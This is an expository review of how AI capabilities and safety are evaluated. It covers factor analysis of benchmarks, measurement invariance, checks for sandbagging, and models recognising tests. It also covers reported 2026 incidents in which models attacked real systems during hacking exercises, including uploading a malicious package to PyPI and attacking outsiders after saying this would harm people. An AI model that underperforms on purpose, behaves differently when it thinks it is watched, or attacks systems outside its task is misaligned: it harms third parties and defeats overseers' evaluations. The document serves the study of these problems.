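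A high correlation with capability does not make a safety test invalid. Spotting toxic comments takes skill, and more capable models may really be better at it. The correlation undermines only the claim that a developer has improved safety beyond what general improvement would bring. If a safety score correlates at 0.8 with capability, capability accounts for 64% of its variance. If the safety score's reliability is 0.9, another 10% is noise, which leaves 26% that could reflect safety specifically. A developer who wants credit for safety work should show that its model scores higher than models of similar capability.

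Nor does a low correlation make a safety test good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random numbers would correlate with nothing.

### Why capability scores rise together

Researchers often analyse such correlations with *factor analysis*, which explains many test scores by a few unobserved factors. In the simplest version, a model's scores x depend on its factors f, on weights L called *loadings*, and on an error e for each test:

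x = Lf + e

A single factor usually explains most of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks, though from only 19 models. It also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge.

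A first factor can account for a large share of the variance even when tests correlate only moderately. If every pair of m tests correlates at r, the first principal component, which is closely related to the first factor, accounts for (1 + (m − 1)r) / m of the variance. For five tests that correlate at 0.5, that is 60%.

The correlation between two tests also depends on which models take them. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and a skill specific to the test, and the specific skills have a standard deviation of 1. In a mixture of tiny and huge models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 3, and two tests would then correlate at 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Among leading models, where general ability might have a standard deviation of 1, the same two tests would correlate at 0.5. So even if reasoning and knowledge tests can't be told apart across models of every size,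 they may rank the five best models differently.

The dominant factor has at least four possible explanations. The simplest is that models have one general ability. If so, training that raises it should improve scores on every test, including tests with new formats, and scores on different tests should still correlate among models of similar size and training. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tries to show that creativity is more than general ability by removing the effect of reasoning ability from 83 models' creativity scores. A common creativity factor remained, but the paper measured reasoning with one kind of letter puzzle, which can't represent everything a general ability might include.

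Model size may also help explain why scores on different tasks are correlated. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters, so size explains only part of the correlation. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on more text can beat a larger one. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, suggest that the common factor may be the computing power used in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

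Shared training data would also make scores rise together, because related models inherit the same strengths. Testers could reduce this effect by keeping one model from each family, or by giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it. Every task in Kearns's data was multiple choice, so we can't use his results to separate the effect of shared format from that of ability.

### A model with size built in

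Kearns designed the *structured capabilities model* to separate an AI model's size from its ability. In it, size influences a few capabilities, these influence task scores along S-shaped curves, and each task has its own error. An ordinary factor analysis of his data had produced one factor with 72% of the shared variance. The new model produced three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, grasping meaning (as in detecting sarcasm), and keeping track of many steps. He concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was a stand-in for size.

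Kearns's own results count against that conclusion. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curves but without size, and its three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) as in the version with size. If he were right about size, the dominant factor should have come back when he left size out. The curves seem to have split that factor instead.

The three capabilities might still be real. If so, they would have to reappear in other tasks, including ones with written answers, and in newer models whose results depend on how long they reason as well as on their size. Kearns acknowledges that his data are observational and can't show that a capability causes a score.

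### Starting from a theory

Factor analysis starts from existing tests. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for starting with a theory in the form of a *nomological network*, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl. The network describes how a construct relates to other constructs and to things that testers can observe. The tester lays out the network, builds a test for each narrow task in it, and checks whether the scores correlate as the network predicts.

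For reasoning, Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used to define AGI. His example map predicts that reasoning scores will rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores, which is hard to establish for reasoning in a language model. Kane's chain of inferences does not require this, but Freiesleben thinks it offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. His approach is compatible with Kane's, since a map can supply the meaning that Kane's argument needs.

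Checking the map is useful only if the results could show that it is wrong. Kearns describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort the benchmark scores of 591 models according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities. No such arrangement fitted the scores acceptably. They ended up with a general factor and a second one that combined reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Freiesleben advises testers to suspect the benchmarks first when theory and data disagree. That is reasonable here, because nobody had designed those benchmarks to measure the theory's abilities. But a tester who always followed the advice would never have to revise the theory. One remedy is for testers to state in advance which tests they trust and what result would make them change the map.

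### The same item in people and machines

Borrowing a human theory raises the question of whether an item measures the same thing in a model as in a person. *Measurement invariance* is the property that test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If X is the score, ξ the level of the construct and g the group, then

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

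where F is the distribution of scores.

*How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* (Fauss, 2025), by a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, gives an example of how a test could fail to measure what its name says. A critical thinking test may assume that everybody knows the compass directions, but a highly literate model might lack such basic skills. Suppose that 20 of the test's 100 items depend on directions, and that a group of people and a group of models are equally good at critical thinking. Both groups get 70% of the other 80 items right, but on the 20 direction items the people get 70% and the models 40%. The people then average 70 points and the models 64, even though the two groups are equally good at critical thinking.

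A tester could find those 20 items by comparing how people and models with the same score on the rest of the test do on each item. This method fails if every item favors one group equally. For example, if a model has seen the whole test in training, no single item will stand out.

Sühr and colleagues checked invariance with a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks how far respondents agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variance in answers (0.60²). When the researchers gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait accounted for about 6%. They conclude that the item can't be used to measure the personality of language models.

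The comparison has a weakness that they partly concede. The human loading describes differences between people, while the model's loading describes differences between repeated runs of one model, which may have nearly the same level of a trait in every run. A loading of this kind shrinks when the trait varies less. If the item worked exactly as it does in people, but open-mindedness varied only about a third as much between runs as between people, the loading would still fall from 0.60 to about 0.25. A fairer test would compare many people with many different models. The result does show that nobody can assume invariance, so a developer who wants to report a model's "personality" has to provide evidence that invariance holds.

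### Should AI take human tests?

In their ICML 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues conclude from such cases that it is an error to treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of the same human trait until somebody has validated the test for models, because test makers calibrate a human test on a particular population. They want researchers to develop constructs and tests specifically for AI.

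A model's average score on a personality questionnaire can be close to the human average even if the model ignores what the statements say. These questionnaires usually contain statements that are scored in opposite directions, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet". A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets a 4 for one and, after reversal, a 2 for the other. Its average is 3, which is close to the human average.

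Freiesleben would reply that people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend. Starting from the human theory keeps the technical meaning close to the ordinary one, and testers can revise the theory where models differ. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise rely on a large human sample for comparison. With an AI-specific scale, by contrast, a hospital manager couldn't tell whether a score of 166 was good enough.

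Making the claim specific resolves much of the dispute. "This model translated these contracts more accurately than 90 of 100 professional translators" describes performance, so it requires the same contracts, similar conditions and fair marking, but no assumption that the model and the translators share a mental trait. "This model understands law as well as a lawyer" does require that kind of assumption, because people will use it to predict how the model does on work that nobody has tested. Human baselines are sound for the first kind of claim, but Sühr and colleagues are right to demand more evidence for the second. They also accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative.

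### Forecasting performance on new tasks

The most useful evidence for such broader claims is that scores predict performance that testers observe separately. University entrance exams have this support, because students' scores correlate with their later success. Fauss points out that a model can score very well on the same exam but won't attend university, so claims based on its score need other evidence.

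In a test by Kearns, models' performance on 18 puzzle tasks predicted their performance on a 19th much better than model size did. He removed each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the missing task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 3.56 when he predicted from size alone, 1.47 with an existing method that summarises benchmark scores by principal components, and 1.16 with his structured model.

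His model's advantage over the existing method is doubtful, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and a single task about working out when events happened accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. The forecast also required results from thousands of weaker models on the "new" task. All the tasks were multiple-choice puzzles, so the results don't show how well such scores would predict performance at office work.

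Models' rankings seem to carry over to new data better than their scores do. Sühr and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks. Models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. Other researchers have found cases where performance on the original and new data was unrelated or moved in opposite directions. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Companies' language models don't meet that condition, and neither does a comparison between a model and a person.

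The early evidence is worse for questionnaires designed for humans. Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality. The models' rankings on these tests did not match how they behaved in related practical tasks.

A company choosing a customer service model could collect better evidence by recording a forecast, based on each candidate's benchmark scores, of the share of real enquiries it will resolve, and then comparing the forecasts with the results. The benchmarks would have to lead to a better choice than a simple rule, such as picking the newest model. Fauss expects companies' own tests to become more informative as they add cases that earlier models mishandled. But companies often keep these tests private, so outsiders can't use the results to learn which public benchmarks predict performance on real work.

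## Safety evaluations and ordinary behaviour

A company that can forecast how many enquiries a customer service model will resolve still doesn't know whether the model will lie to customers to close enquiries sooner. The psychologist Lee Cronbach drew this distinction in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing*. Tests of *maximum performance* measure how well people can do when trying their hardest, as in a typing test for an office job, while tests of *typical performance* measure what people usually do, such as how carefully they check their letters on an ordinary day.

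AI safety testers need to measure both maximum and typical performance. A test for a dangerous capability, such as hacking, measures maximum performance, because a criminal would try to get the most out of the model. A test of honesty, or of whether an agent follows its instructions, measures typical performance.

In tests of both capability and behaviour, a reassuring result is weaker evidence than a worrying one. A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown it can do so, provided that no answers leaked, but a failure may only mean that the tester didn't elicit its full ability. Similarly, one lie shows that a model sometimes lies, but a thousand honest answers don't establish how it would behave in other circumstances.

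Some tests that look like conduct tests really measure maximum performance. A model can get full marks in an ethics quiz by knowing which answers the examiner wants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found how poorly such knowledge can predict conduct when it tested models' hacking skills with internet access in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose owner had nothing to do with the test.

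Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed the task in a simulation from the point just before that attack. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's owner was a real person outside the exercise. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm somebody. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "do not attack", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, they found a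 clear gap in just three models.

### Why a low score may hide a dangerous ability

Poor instructions can make a capable model fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and noticed that the model occasionally misread subtle instructions. A user who worded the request differently might have got a better result. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on the trend in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

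Too few attempts can have the same effect. If a model succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A tester who makes one attempt per task will usually record a failure, but a criminal can keep trying. More attempts help less when a model fails for the same reason each time, as METR's agents often did.

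The most troublesome possibility is that a model deliberately underperforms, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. A model might do this if, for example, its training has taught it that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. A developer who wants to rely on low scores therefore has to argue that the model was trying to do well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its misalignment section with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that this claim may be wrong.

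### Checks on effort

Psychologists face this problem when a patient has something to gain from appearing impaired, such as compensation for a head injury. One check is to show the patient 50 pictures, later pair each with a new picture, and ask which of the two the patient saw before. Somebody with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing, and would score 15 or lower only about three times in 1,000. A patient who scores that low has therefore probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

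The same calculation works for a model on multiple-choice questions, but it detects only clumsy underperformance, because a patient or model that gets half the two-choice questions right looks the same as one that is guessing. Testers must also count refusals separately from wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused many questions on WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge.

A more sensitive check looks for test-takers that fail easy items but pass much harder ones, a pattern that can also indicate leaked items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of more than 5,000 safety questions from the answers of 192 models, then instructed models to underperform. The check caught 90% of runs in which a model underperformed only on certain topics, and 97% of those in which particular features of an item triggered the underperformance.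 It also wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs.

If deliberate underperformance is rare, most of the runs that the check flags will be honest. Suppose it occurs in ten of 1,000 runs. The check would catch nine of those ten but would also flag 99 of the 990 honest runs, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The flags are useful for deciding which runs to examine more closely, but they don't prove that the underperformance was deliberate.

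A model that deliberately underperforms by the same amount on everything looks like a less able model. Rivera and colleagues detected 84% of such cases by comparing the model's ability on 40 items with its earlier record, and more by comparing individual answers. Both methods need a record from when the model was not underperforming, which a new model doesn't have. The models they tested had also been told to underperform, and a model that had learned to do so in training might be harder to detect.

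METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead. This evidence is better than a score alone, but it depends on the written reasoning being a fair record of why the model acted and on OpenAI's answers being correct.

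### From good conduct in a test to good conduct in use

Suppose a developer gives an accounting agent 1,000 simulated tasks in which it could cover up a mistake, and it admits the mistake in 990. To infer that the agent will cover up about 1% of its mistakes at work, the developer has to assume that the simulated mistakes resemble real ones and that the agent acts the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The second assumption is less familiar because knowing that an arithmetic exam is an exam doesn't make it easier.

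Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises a test, m₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the others. Then

misconduct in the test = r m₁ + (1 − r) m₀

If the agent recognises 80% of the tests and never covers up a mistake in those, an overall rate of 1% means that m₀ is 5%. A customer whose work never looks like a test would then see cover-ups at five times the rate the developer reported. The reported rate can also be too high, if the agent covers up mistakes only when it believes that the company and its accounts are imaginary.

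Job applicants create the first of these errors when they fill in personality questionnaires. They can usually tell that the employer wants someone hard-working, and many adjust their answers to fit, which psychologists call *faking good*. To detect this, some questionnaires include statements that are true of almost nobody, such as "I have never been late". That check doesn't transfer well to a language model, because such a statement may be true of it.

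Models can also learn to show the outward signs of good behaviour without behaving well. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) gives the example of a model that says it may be wrong but whose confidence bears little relation to how often it is right. Evaluators can test for this by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy, which it can't improve by sounding modest.

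Psychologists also use *unobtrusive measures*, which record behaviour without giving the subject anything that looks like a test. A museum can learn which exhibits are popular from how fast the floor wears out in front of them. The equivalent for AI is reviewing records of work that nobody set up as a test of conduct. This avoids most of the problem of models recognising tests, but the records contain few dangerous situations, and reviewers can find misconduct only after it has happened.

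### How often models recognise a test

Anthropic publishes one measure of test recognition in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines transcripts from an automated audit of the model's conduct, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link a specific choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

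cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap. A transcript in which the model abandoned a theft because it suspected a test and one in which it merely wrote a tidier report could both count towards the 43%, though only the first should lower anybody's confidence in the audit.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured both how models behaved and whether they recognised that an exercise was simulated. They placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target that earlier attempts had failed to break into. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

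| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The two zeros mean different things. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so its zero may reflect limited skill more than good conduct, and a more capable successor with the same dispositions could do worse.

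Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that distort such results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, which would exaggerate the danger. This is a particular problem for Astra's 32%. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back, which would hide the danger. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models, which have the good scores, raised it far more often.

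### When models take the real world for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic had said that the models in the first three incidents attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

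The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later took each result the model had received during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding history, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions during the incident.

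Anthropic then restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and planted evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs without this evidence and 88% with it, but it acted against outside systems in about 45% of runs either way. It stopped pursuing the original upload route completely only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

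Believing that it was in a test made Mythos 5 behave worse, since removing all doubt changed what it did. But this was not an honest mistake of the kind that would excuse a person, because the model could recognise the evidence and often carried on even after writing that the target might be real. The other incidents had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it, and it attacked much less often once Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, though it continued in most reruns.

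Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments may partly measure the model's tendency to continue what it started, because a rerun begins in the middle of a transcript, after the model has already done questionable things.

### Did the newer models improve?

Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's exercises, the same two newer models attacked outsiders in at most 1% of runs. That is a difference of a factor of 30 or more, which is large even though the two institutions counted different actions. Mythos 5 misbehaved much more often than the newer models in both tests. This agreement has some value, since safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently, but neither test's rates should be taken as the rates in ordinary use.

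XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institutions also disagree about the cause of the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. It found that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a test kept out of the training. AISI says it can't rule out that the improvement came from the model recognising tests more often.

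Both may be right, but AISI's caution fits the evidence better. A model may still recognise Anthropic's held-out test as a test and reason more carefully because of it. Comparing runs where the model did and didn't recognise the test wouldn't settle the matter, because a contrived scenario may be both easier to recognise and more tempting. A better experiment would keep the temptation the same, vary only the signs that the scenario is a test, and check whether the newer models' advantage remained when those signs were weakest.

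Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because some models have written the same thing during real use. Good conduct deserves much less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

### What METR could not rule out

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that tend to act against what the developer intends. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate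 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

In Cronbach's terms, the reviewers accepted a claim about typical performance largely on evidence about maximum performance. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect, whatever its dispositions. But this argument stops applying when a more capable model arrives, and it fails if the model was hiding what it could do. Evidence about dispositions would stay relevant for longer, but the reviewers found that evidence inadequate. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the model may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

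Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

### Rare and serious behaviour

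For behaviour that would do great harm, even a low rate matters, and a clean record supports less than it seems to. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no misconduct in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and for large n it is close to

p = 3 / n

A hundred trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. Claiming a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a rate below one in a million takes 3 million.

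A thousand clean runs of one scenario show almost nothing about how a model will behave in a different one. If a model's conduct depends mostly on the scenario, AISI's 100 exercises amount to a number of trials much closer to 100 than to the total number of runs. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. If the model recognised every one of 30,000 trials as a test, they show only how it behaves in tests it recognises.

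Anthropic's first search for incidents illustrates how random sampling can miss a serious problem. It covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found six runs that attacked real systems, or roughly one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have contained none of them about 96% of the time. Yet when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The behaviour was rare because the situation was rare:

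overall rate = rate of the situation × rate of misconduct within it

Testers can measure the second factor with a few dozen runs if they know which situation to build, so the problem is coverage. Anthropic admits it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A blueprint for conduct tests should therefore list circumstances that might produce misconduct, such as an impossible task, unclear permission or a plan already under way, and combine them. No blueprint will include every dangerous combination, so testers still need records of real use to find the ones they didn't think of.

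Some misconduct appears only in long, integrated tasks. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder near the points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions, telling it to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. A short test that gives an instruction and checks the next action would measure the 90% rate but not the decline.

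Conduct tests also need unpredictable items. Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests and published the PyPI transcript so that others can study it. Both decisions are reasonable, but later models may learn from such material to recognise that particular trap. An audit item would keep the temptation and change everything else. For example, it could give an accounting agent books that it can't honestly balance. A model that passes the hacking exercise but falsifies the accounts has learned only how to pass that exercise.

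For the worst outcomes, nobody can run 3 million realistic trials, and even one failure in real use would be too many, so testers have to limit what a model can do if it misbehaves. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access in exercises like the one in July, which protects outsiders even if every conduct test was wrong.
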